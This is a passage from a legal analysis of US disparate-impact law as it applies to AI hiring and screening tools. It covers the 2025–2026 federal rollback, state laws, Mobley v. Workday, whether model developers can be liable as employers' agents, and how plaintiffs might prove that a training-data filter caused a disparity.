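This reduces the legal value of much of the research on training data, because the better experiments measured changes in tone and opinion, which the statutes mostly do not cover.

### The federal withdrawal

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which adopts a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability and, according to Banks and colleagues, to reconsider pending proceedings and consent decrees that rely on the doctrine. The order binds federal agencies, but it cannot amend a statute, and it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing or control how courts rule.

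The Justice Department followed in December 2025 by removing the disparate-impact provision from its Title VI regulations. Individuals had been unable to sue under that provision since 2001, so the change ended only the department's own enforcement against bodies it funds, such as police departments. Other departments have their own Title VI regulations, which this rule did not repeal.

In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its regulation on discriminatory effects and leaving the standard to the courts. Plaintiffs would lose a written test that courts can consult, but they could still bring disparate-impact claims because those come from the *Inclusive Communities* decision, which the department cannot repeal.

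The change for credit was larger. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, issued a final rule deleting every reference to an "effects test." Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives July 21 as the effective date and cautions that courts may not agree with the Bureau. In May, fair housing groups sued over the changes.

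In June the Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions. In the one on credit, dated June 12 and addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the office concludes that the credit statute creates no disparate-impact liability. It compares the statute's wording with that of the employment, age and housing statutes, which, unlike the credit statute, each have a clause about consequences introduced by the word "otherwise".

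That is a serious argument, although the same office advised in 2018 that the opposite interpretation was reasonable. Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, and the office now looks for the statute's single best meaning. For the same reason, courts need not accept the Bureau's new rule. A plaintiff who was denied a car loan or credit card can still cite the older lower-court decisions, but has a real chance of losing because of the statute's wording.

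### The Title VII opinion and its legal force

The opinion on Title VII, dated June 9, is less sweeping because Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the claim exists but argues that the EEOC's version of it pressures employers to make decisions based on race. To avoid that result, it reads the statute in three ways:

1. An employer satisfies the business-necessity defence by showing that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
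2. The plaintiff must allege with supporting facts, and later prove, that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
3. The plaintiff must prove that an available alternative would cause less disparity and serve the employer's purpose equally well, taking cost into account.

The office also presumes that common requirements, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are job-related. A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), the group objects that Title VII has since 1964 forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not mention motive. The group also warns that the opinion would let employers use AI tools that nobody had checked against the job's requirements.

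The former leaders have the stronger textual argument about the presumption that a practice is job related. It comes close to undoing the 1991 amendment, which put the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer. The second reading has more support, since the text requires the plaintiff to show that a particular practice causes the disparity.

Plaintiffs still cannot rely on a statute's text alone. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had amended to reach discriminatory results. The Court now requires circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel proposes reading Title VII in much the same way. The former EEOC leaders reply that *Callais* arose from race-based redistricting, a very different setting, and that no Supreme Court decision has yet extended it to employment.

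For now the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) adds that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims through the EEOC. An applicant must file a charge with the agency before suing, but can sue even if the agency disagrees with the claim. The opinion does not challenge the age statute, because age does not receive the same constitutional scrutiny as race.

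Its influence within the government has been wider. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, cited the opinion when it removed the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its regulations, effective July 31, 2026. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures and that the effect on private employers is limited.

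### Later steps by the agencies

The EEOC voted on June 30 to rescind its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. That guidance told employers when they could take race or sex into account to correct past discrimination, so rescinding it did not change the disparate-impact test. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting the annual reports in which private employers with 100 or more employees count their workers by job category, race and sex. Investigators can use these reports to spot a workforce that looks unusual for its industry, but not to determine what a filter did to a model.

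On July 23 the Education Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. If a school district uses a model to flag students for discipline and it flags Black students more often, a student can still allege intentional discrimination, but the department's rules no longer provide for a complaint about unintended effects. The Labor Department had sent the White House a final rule cutting back similar regulations in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

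The FTC announced in early August that it would stop bringing all disparate-impact claims. It had brought them under the credit statute and under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair practices in nearly the whole economy. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, a majority of the commission first supported the Section 5 theory in an October 2022 settlement with an auto dealer. That theory could have been useful against a developer because it did not require the defendant to be an employer, landlord or lender. Courts had little chance to test it, and private individuals cannot sue under Section 5. The FTC says its statement does not preempt state law or bind the commission or the public, so a later commission could change course.

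In October the EEOC voted to rescind the 2012 guidance on employers who screen applicants for past arrests and convictions (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance had been a prominent use of disparate-impact reasoning. Even without it, an applicant can still use the statute to challenge a blanket ban on hiring people with convictions.

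The Uniform Guidelines matter more for a dispute over a ranking tool. They contain the 80% rule of thumb and describe how an employer can validate a test by showing that it relates to job performance. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have finished rescinding them. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and to take public comment separately on the recordkeeping requirements. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review.

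Rescinding the Guidelines would change less than it might seem, because their account of discrimination never had the force of a statute. Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). According to the National Law Review, employers would also lose an accepted way to prove business necessity, because they could no longer do so by following the Guidelines. Courts could keep using the same validation principles, or they could leave employers to defend a ranking tool without an agreed method.

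Together, these steps make the federal government an unlikely plaintiff. That loss matters more for claims about training data than in most hiring cases, because records of what a developer filtered out are usually inside the company. Agencies such as the EEOC and the FTC can demand those records before filing suit. Private plaintiffs generally have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can get them, which requires a plausible account of how data they have never seen caused the disparity.

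### State law

States have their own discrimination laws, and the federal withdrawal does not repeal them. Some states have strengthened theirs.

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate-impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination in December 2025, the same month the Justice Department cut back Title VI. The rules cover employment, housing, credit, contracting and public accommodations (businesses and services open to the public). People can complain to the Division or go directly to state court. The Division's January 2025 guidance on discrimination by automated tools identifies skewed or unrepresentative training data as one possible cause. Few other civil rights agencies have explicitly connected disparate impact to training data.

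Including public accommodations might also widen the range of covered conduct. A service that understood one group's dialect poorly would be treating its own customers unequally, even if no employer or landlord were involved. Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a public accommodation is unsettled. Even if it does, a slanted political answer would be a poor fit, since every user could receive the same one.

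Illinois took a narrower approach. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on a protected ground. The ban covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and several other employment decisions. The amendment also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires them to give notice that they are using AI.

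The Illinois provision does not mention intent or set out a business-necessity defence, so courts will have to decide how much of the three-step test applies. In the invented case, it would give the applicants a direct claim against the employer that used the ranking tool. However, the duty falls on employers, not on a developer that only supplied the underlying model. California has also adopted rules on automated employment decisions, while Colorado has legislated on AI systems more directly.

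State attorneys general can bring their own cases. In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that the company's automated underwriting had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it considered the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. The case shows that a state will pursue unintended discrimination by a model without federal help. But it concerned a lender's choice of input for a lending model, so the state did not have to trace the disparity to text that another company had filtered out years before.

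The federal government may try to stop such cases. Banks and colleagues note that the executive order also directs agencies to explore whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact protections. An order cannot preempt state law by itself, and Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The Justice Department could argue that state rules do this by pushing employers to consider race. If a court accepted that argument, state claims could be challenged on the same grounds as federal ones.

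## When a model's developer can be sued

Title VII, which covers unintended discrimination, places its duties mainly on employers, employment agencies and unions. A company that trains a model is usually none of these to the people the model ranks. Plaintiffs have responded by arguing that a software company can be the employer's agent. The main test of that argument is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California that began in February 2023 and has not yet reached trial.

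### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools relied on biased training data. He did not sue any employer. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has anxiety and depression. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that took applications through Workday's software, and none hired him. He applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that he says matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

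Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him rewrite it. On July 12, 2024, she allowed his disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability to go ahead (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

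Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability each define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin read this to cover an outside company if an employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Several appeals courts had already taken this view. In *Spirt* (1982), one of them held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin saw no reason to treat a program differently from a person doing the same job.

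She limited agent status to vendors whose software takes part in deciding whom to hire. A spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent when the employer uses the program to sort workers by birth date and drop everyone over 40, and an email provider does not become one by carrying the rejection letters. Workday's tools were different because they allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than just applying criteria the employer had set.

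At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that without agent liability, nobody would be liable. The example is persuasive for intentional discrimination but less so for disparate impact, because an employer's ignorance is no defence there and applicants could still sue the employers over the tool's effects.

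Mobley lost on other points. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screens applicants but does not find them. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Even so, Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* describes the ruling as the first on whether developers of hiring software can be independently liable for discrimination. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley that April, before it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring.

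In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join the age claim. The group covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending that they be hired, if Workday then passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Lin again left out people screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, and repeated the spreadsheet comparison. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. That is the number of applications, not people, and it includes many that Workday's AI may never have scored.

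Three rulings in 2026 mostly favored the applicants. On March 6, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (HR Dive, 2026), disagreeing with the two appeals courts that reserve such claims for existing employees. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

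The June 22 ruling concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin had dismissed the claims under that law in March because the plaintiffs had not shown a connection to the state. They then alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools at its California headquarters, and she found that sufficient even for applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also dismissed a race claim by one of the newer plaintiffs because it went beyond the changes she had permitted. This did not affect Mobley's own race claim.

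The California ruling could matter to other companies that train models in the state. But Lin relied on an allegation that the screening and rejections also came from California. A developer that trained a model there but took no part in screening could argue that its case is different.

On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and asked Judge Lin to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is crude,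 because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, but the plaintiffs will need better evidence than their own rejections to answer it. They can't use Workday's bias-testing data, which the court has held to be privileged.

No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. The ruling on agency is one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff may allege, and it does not bind other courts.

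### Whether the agency theory holds up

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That gave Workday a possible argument against Mobley's theory, which might now fail if it depended on the EEOC's support. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the theory never depended on that support.

The argument starts from the fact that Congress did not define "agent" in Title VII. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled meaning in the common law (the law that judges have built up case by case), courts should normally give it that meaning. *Loper Bright* directs courts to find a statute's best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, which include the *Darden* rule. On this view, the end of deference helps Mobley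 because it sends judges back to the common law of agency.

Chang takes the common-law meaning from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law that courts often follow. An agency relationship has four elements:

1. The principal, here the employer, agrees that the agent will act for it.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The principal has a right to control the agent.
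4. The agent agrees to this or performs the service.

An employer that contracts with Workday and uploads its job postings has agreed to the arrangement, and the screening serves the employer's hiring. Control is harder to establish because an employer cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary model or supervise it as it runs. A vendor can therefore argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent, which would put it outside the statute.

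Chang replies that the *Restatement* requires only a right to control, which the principal need not use. A person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgment, as with a lawyer and a client. Employers hand over the moment-to-moment screening, but they can still switch off a vendor's features, change the settings, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract.

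This answers the objection, but customers can also change the settings of a spreadsheet program or stop paying for it, so a right of this kind does not distinguish Workday from the spreadsheet's maker. The only difference is that Workday's customers hand over the decision.

The July 2024 order also fits the *Restatement* less neatly than Chang suggests. Workday had relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Lin distinguished that decision partly because Workday's customers did not appear to control its tools tightly, so suing Workday would not merely duplicate suing them. Although weak control by the employer helps the plaintiff distinguish the Ninth Circuit decision, it hurts the plaintiff's case under the *Restatement*. Lin avoided this conflict by relying on the appeals courts' decisions about delegated functions. A higher court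 that applied the four elements strictly might rule differently.

Chang's argument about *Loper Bright* itself is stronger. Lin's agency reasoning did not depend on deference to the EEOC, and in March 2026 she rejected Workday's similar argument about the age statute.

### Who holds the power to decide

For borderline products, Chang proposes asking who has the power to decide. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone at the employer sees their applications, but not if it only supplies a searchable database of candidates, with no scores or filters.

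Many products fall between these, because they recommend candidates and leave the choice to a recruiter. Chang would look at what recruiters do in practice. If they almost never depart from the recommendation, it works as a decision and the vendor is an agent. Plaintiffs could support such a claim with the vendor's advertising about how much screening time the product saves, or with statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

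The test is sensible, but it makes a vendor's legal status depend on how its customers use its software. A vendor could be the agent of a hurried employer but not of a careful one using the same product. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday now argues that a court could judge agency only job by job, which would make a nationwide class action very hard to maintain.

Some plaintiffs have avoided the question by suing under consumer-reporting laws. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". The applicants, whose lawyers include the former EEOC chair Jenny Yang, sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a California law on investigative consumer reports. These laws regulate companies that compile reports on people, so the plaintiffs need not show that Eightfold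 made any hiring decisions or that any group did worse. A win would establish rights to notice, access and correction, but not that the rankings discriminate.

### Tenant-screening companies

The Fair Housing Act offers another way to avoid the agency question because its ban on making a home unavailable is not limited to landlords. Two cases against tenant-screening companies show how much this helps.

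In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a Black woman with a housing voucher applied for an apartment in Massachusetts, and the building's managers turned her down over her SafeRent score. She and other plaintiffs alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which pay much of a holder's rent. In 2023 a federal judge allowed housing discrimination claims to proceed against SafeRent, although it neither owned nor managed the building. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside organisation validated the score.

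*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* arose when Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her apartment. CoreLogic's software reported to the property manager that he had a disqualifying criminal record, which was a shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction. An early ruling let the housing claims go forward, but after the trial, in 2023, the judge rejected them because the landlord had chosen which kinds of record would count and had made the decision about the son. CoreLogic lost only on a claim about access to the son's file. The plaintiffs appealed, so the ruling may not be final.

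The two outcomes are consistent with Lin's spreadsheet example. SafeRent allegedly chose what its score measured, while CoreLogic searched for what the landlord had asked it to find. A developer whose data choices influence a score looks more like SafeRent, since no landlord asked for those choices. But the housing statute's wider wording removes only the objection that the developer is the wrong kind of defendant. The plaintiff must still show that the developer's choice, rather than the landlord's, made the home unavailable.

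### California's definition, aiding and interference

California's employment regulations now include something close to Lin's theory. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent as anyone acting for an employer, "directly or indirectly", to exercise a function employers traditionally exercise, including through an automated decision system. The California Supreme Court had already held, in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's employment law. Maatman and colleagues report that Lin relied on *Raines* in June when she held that the claim against Workday does not require first proving one against its customers.

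The agency theory is settled only in California, though Chang treats the regulation as evidence that it has become settled generally. Even in California, the defendant must be exercising an employer's function. A plaintiff might argue that the word "indirectly" covers the company whose model a vendor uses, but supplying a component is not obviously the same as screening applicants.

California also forbids anyone, agent or not, to aid or abet employment discrimination. The plaintiff must show that the employer discriminated and that the defendant knew this and gave substantial help. Mobley's aiding claim failed in 2024 because he identified neither wrongdoing by an employer nor knowledge of it by Workday. The knowledge requirement makes the rule hard to apply when a word list has a side effect that the developer hasn't noticed. The rule could matter more if a customer showed the developer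 that the model was producing unlawful rankings and the developer kept supplying it for that purpose.

Some courts have also held a company liable under Title VII for interfering with a person's job prospects at a different employer. The classic example is a hospital that allegedly kept a male private nurse from working for female patients. Lin's order did not rule on this interference theory, but it quotes a Ninth Circuit requirement that the defendant have "some peculiar control" over the person's relationship with the direct employer. A vendor whose software blocks applications might have that control. The developer of a model inside that software influences the result but cannot admit or exclude anyone.

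### Four kinds of developer

A developer's legal position under these rules depends heavily on its place in the supply chain. The table shows the likely position in an employment case, assuming that higher courts accept Lin's theory.

| Developer | Part in the hiring decision | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor that trains its own ranking model | Chooses the data and ranks the applicants | Agent, if employers rely on the rankings |
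| Vendor that adapts another company's model | Ranks the applicants with a model it only partly trained | Agent on the same condition, whoever made the earlier data choices |
| Laboratory that sells access to a general-purpose model | Runs the model but usually has no hiring role | Probably not an agent, unless it offers the model for screening |
| Publisher of downloadable weights | None after publication | Almost certainly not an agent |

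A vendor that trains its own ranking model is the easiest developer to sue. It both chooses the training data and performs the function the employer delegated to it, so a plaintiff does not have to look for a separate company that trained the model.

A vendor that adapts someone else's model performs the same function, and probably could not avoid liability by blaming the original developer. The court in *Spirt* focused on the employer's handing over responsibility for benefits, not on how the administrator calculated its figures. A July 2025 ruling in *Mobley* also supports this view. Workday wanted to exclude features from HiredScore, which it bought in 2024, from the age claim because they ran on a separate technology platform. According to Chang, Lin included them because the claim concerned what the software did in hiring, regardless of which product did it. Workday has also said that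 one of its tools only connects employers to other companies' AI. If the evidence supports this, the company producing those scores would be the more natural defendant.

A laboratory that sells access to a general-purpose model is the hardest case to classify. If an employer sends it 5,000 résumés and asks it to rank them by suitability, the model does much more than a spreadsheet would, because it has to supply the criteria for "suitability". That resembles the participation Lin described. But the laboratory may not know that its customer is hiring, and it is hard to say that a company has agreed to act for an employer in a task it does not know about.

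Chang does not discuss an employer that ranks applicants this way, but contrasts *Mobley* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case about a general-purpose model. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, received a false answer and recognised that it was false within about an hour and a half. The court ruled for OpenAI, and on Chang's reading the user still made the decision. A recruiter who reads one answer critically is in much the same position as the journalist, but an employer that accepts the ranking of 5,000 people without opening their files is not. Chang's test would suggest that this employer has delegated the decision, though perhaps not to anyone who agreed to make it. A laboratory that advertised a recruiting product, or signed a contract to screen applicants, would remove that doubt and be in Workday's position.

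The case for suing a publisher of downloadable weights is even weaker. The employer or its vendor runs the model on its own machines, and the publisher cannot see the applications, change the settings or stop the screening. Chang concludes that no agency relationship arises, because no employer has delegated anything to the publisher. That seems right even if the publisher filtered its training data carelessly.

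### Why the earliest choices are the hardest to reach

In the opening hypothetical, the company that applied the word list trained a general-purpose model. The employer delegated screening to the supplier of the ranking tool. If that supplier was a vendor, it bought access to a model, and this purchase of computing did not obviously transfer hiring authority. The model's developer may have used a dataset that others had already filtered with a word list written for a search engine. Companies further back in this chain know less about the eventual applicants and have less say over them, but they chose the data.

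Common-law agency recognises subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of the work it has accepted for the principal. A plaintiff could argue that a laboratory becomes the employer's subagent when a vendor sends job applications to the laboratory's model. But a subagent must agree to act for the principal, and an ordinary customer agreement for access to a model contains little about hiring. The argument would be stronger if the laboratory had helped the vendor build the ranking tool.

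Liability therefore tends to fall on companies that cannot correct the original choice. A vendor can retrain the model to some extent, replace it, or stop using it for ranking, but it cannot put back the pages that the filter removed before training.

### Passing the cost back by contract

In principle, contracts could shift the cost of a successful claim by applicants to the developer that made the curation choice. The developer could promise to cover the vendor's losses (an indemnity), and the vendor could do the same for the employer. Chang regards this as the normal way to divide the risk, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnity terms with its more than 10,000 customers. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to check these terms, along with what the vendor promises about bias testing and whether the employer may audit it.

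A developer with many customers can refuse to promise to cover a vendor's losses, or can cap the amount. Open-weight licences commonly provide the model "as is", with no warranty, so a vendor that downloads such a model may have no one to claim against. Even a generous promise may require proof that the loss came from the developer's data and not from the vendor's later training or the employer's settings. Applicants gain no claim of their own from a contract between companies.

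Courts might not enforce every such promise either. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a property developer had settled claims that its buildings were inaccessible to disabled people and wanted its architect to cover the cost. The Fourth Circuit held that federal law barred this, because an owner able to pass on all its liability would have less reason to obey the housing and disability statutes. A court could apply the same reasoning to an employer that tried to shift its whole Title VII liability to a vendor. The Supreme Court also held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that Title VII gives employers no general right to make others share the cost.

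### Whether liability should go further upstream

The main arguments for allowing suits against the original developer concern information and scale. The developer knows what data it removed, or could find out, and it can train a comparison model, which few employers could afford to do. One filter may also affect applicants at thousands of employers. Each employer may see too few applicants from a group for a disparity to be statistically significant, even if the pooled figures would show a clear one, so suing employers one at a time could miss a widespread effect.

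One argument against holding developers liable is that Congress assigned duties in Title VII by role, and the word "agent" would mean little if courts applied it to every distant supplier. Developers would also struggle to use the defence that a practice is job-related. A company that filters web pages for a general-purpose model has no particular job in mind, so it cannot show that the filter suits the work of a nurse or an accountant. It might respond to the risk of being sued by forbidding customers to use its model in hiring or by no longer publishing weights, and neither would necessarily make hiring fairer. Employers are already liable for the unequal effects of the tools they choose.

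Chang answers the objection that agency liability would burden industry by noting that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades. That is a good answer for Workday, whose business includes screening applicants, but it does not apply to a laboratory that has never agreed to screen anyone. Chang does not propose extending agency liability to publishers of model weights.

The current statutes are better read as reaching no further than the company that takes on the hiring function, whether or not it trained the model. A legislature that wanted to reach further could require upstream developers to disclose their filters and test for unequal effects, without treating them as employers. Courts could still treat a developer as an agent once it offers its model for screening applicants, because it can then find out what jobs they want and measure how the model ranks them.

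## Proving that a data choice caused the disparity

If a court accepts that the developer is a proper defendant, the applicants must then prove that a particular practice caused the gap between the groups. They object to the word-list filter, but the ranking tool also reflects the choice of sources, the post-training, the vendor's scoring rules and the wording of the employer's job posting. Any of these could have widened the gap, so the applicants have to isolate the filter's effect.

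### The duty to name a practice

The requirement comes from *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, lost several promotions to white candidates because of supervisors' subjective judgments. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims over such judgments. Four justices, worried that employers would adopt quotas to protect themselves, added that a plaintiff must isolate and identify the specific practices behind a disparity.

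A majority adopted that requirement a year later in *Wards Cove*. The workers had shown mainly that nonwhite employees held most of the cannery jobs and white employees most of the others. The Court sent the case back for proof that specific parts of the hiring process had caused the imbalance. Congress changed the employer's burden in 1991 but kept this requirement for plaintiffs. The Office of Legal Counsel gives the practical reason that an employer cannot show business necessity for a practice nobody has identified.

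Congress's exception allows a court to treat a process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". The 1991 Act lets courts consult only one piece of legislative history on this point, a short memorandum in the Congressional Record. The memorandum's example is the height and weight requirements in *Dothard*, which Alabama used together to measure the strength of prison guards.

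In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the defendant wanted the Court to look at the process as a whole. State employees seeking promotion to supervisor had to pass a written exam, which 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, and argued that this final result cured the exam's disparity. The Court disagreed, 5–4, because Title VII protects individuals, and those who failed the exam had lost their chance no matter how many others of their race were promoted.

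*Teal* helps applicants whom a ranking tool screens out early, because the employer cannot defend the screening by showing that it later hired generously from their group. It helps less with a challenge to one step in a model's training, such as a web-page filter. Each candidate passed or failed the Connecticut exam, whereas the filter's effect is mixed into a single score with the effects of everything else. If later training raised the same applicants' scores by as much as the filter had lowered them, nobody would have lost an interview because of the filter.

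### Whether one filter is a practice

A plaintiff can argue that the filter easily qualifies as a particular practice because somebody chose it, it consists of a word list and a few lines of code, and the developer could turn it off and leave everything else the same. The statute requires a practice that "causes" a disparity, but that practice need not be the last step before the decision.

The developer's best reply is that Title VII requires an *employment* practice, and removing web pages is not one in any ordinary sense. *Griggs* supports this reading. Duke Power required two aptitude tests that outside publishers had prepared. The practice the workers challenged was the company's use of the tests, not the publishers' choice of questions, even though a badly chosen question might have explained why fewer Black workers passed.

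The developer's answer fits Title VII better, but it isn't necessarily bad for applicants. They can challenge the ranking as the employment practice and use the filter as evidence of why the ranking is unequal. They would then have to prove only that the ranking caused the gap, not how much of it came from the filter.

Judge Lin has taken roughly this approach in *Mobley*. In its 2025 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a "unified policy", regardless of how much weight each employer gave the results. Training data was a secondary factor in the 2024 ruling. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) quotes the key passage, in which the court relied on the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and the allegation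 of "biased training data". Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* describes the challenged practice slightly more broadly, as the use of screening tools "including training data from personality tests".

This approach works only against a company that does the ranking. If an upstream developer only filtered web pages and trained a model on the rest, the applicants need the filter itself to count as the practice.

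The exception for inseparable elements has a similar limit. Applicants could invoke it by arguing that nobody can identify which part of a trained network came from a word list. The memorandum's example supports this argument, since a model that produces one score is at least as integrated as a pair of height and weight rules. But the exception covers the elements of "a respondent's decisionmaking process", and the upstream developer made no decision about the applicants.

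A developer could also reply that retraining without the filter separates the elements. The exception therefore becomes harder to use as researchers get better at isolating a filter's effect. No court seems to have decided whether the exception applies when separating the elements would cost millions of dollars, but the words "not capable" suggest that expense alone is not enough.

### Robust causality

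In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, a nonprofit claimed that Texas officials had directed too many tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black city neighborhoods and too few to white suburbs. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims but required "robust causality", so that defendants would not be liable for "racial disparities they did not create". It warned that causation may be hard to prove when many factors influence where developers build. The nonprofit lost in the trial court the following year, partly because it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy.

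Lower courts disagree about how much proof of causation is required. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a trailer park required every adult resident to document legal status. The Fourth Circuit found that statistics showing the rule would exclude Latinos at a much higher rate were enough to show a causal link. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), the Fifth Circuit rejected a complaint against landlords who refused housing vouchers, criticizing it for, among other things, giving no figures for the area's racial makeup before and after the landlords adopted the policy.

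An ablation would answer the Fifth Circuit's criticism well. It gives a cleaner comparison than a housing market could, because only the filter has to change. But the Office of Legal Counsel wants Title VII plaintiffs to allege facts showing causation when they first sue, and they won't have a retrained model by then.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The employer's tool scores 400 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and passes everyone above a fixed score. The filter had removed text in group B's dialect from the training data. The developer then retrains the model without the filter and repeats the same post-training. The developer also has the vendor rebuild the tool and score the same 600 people.

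| Version of the model | Group A passed | Group B passed | Gap | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 200 of 400 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 15 points | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Without the filter | 200 of 400 (50%) | 82 of 200 (41%) | 9 points | 0.82 | 2.1 |

The impact ratio is 35/50, or 70%, for the original tool and 41/50, or 82%, for the retrained one. The original tool fails the EEOC's four-fifths (80%) rule of thumb, and the retrained one narrowly passes.

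The last column measures how surprising the gap would be if group membership made no difference. It divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

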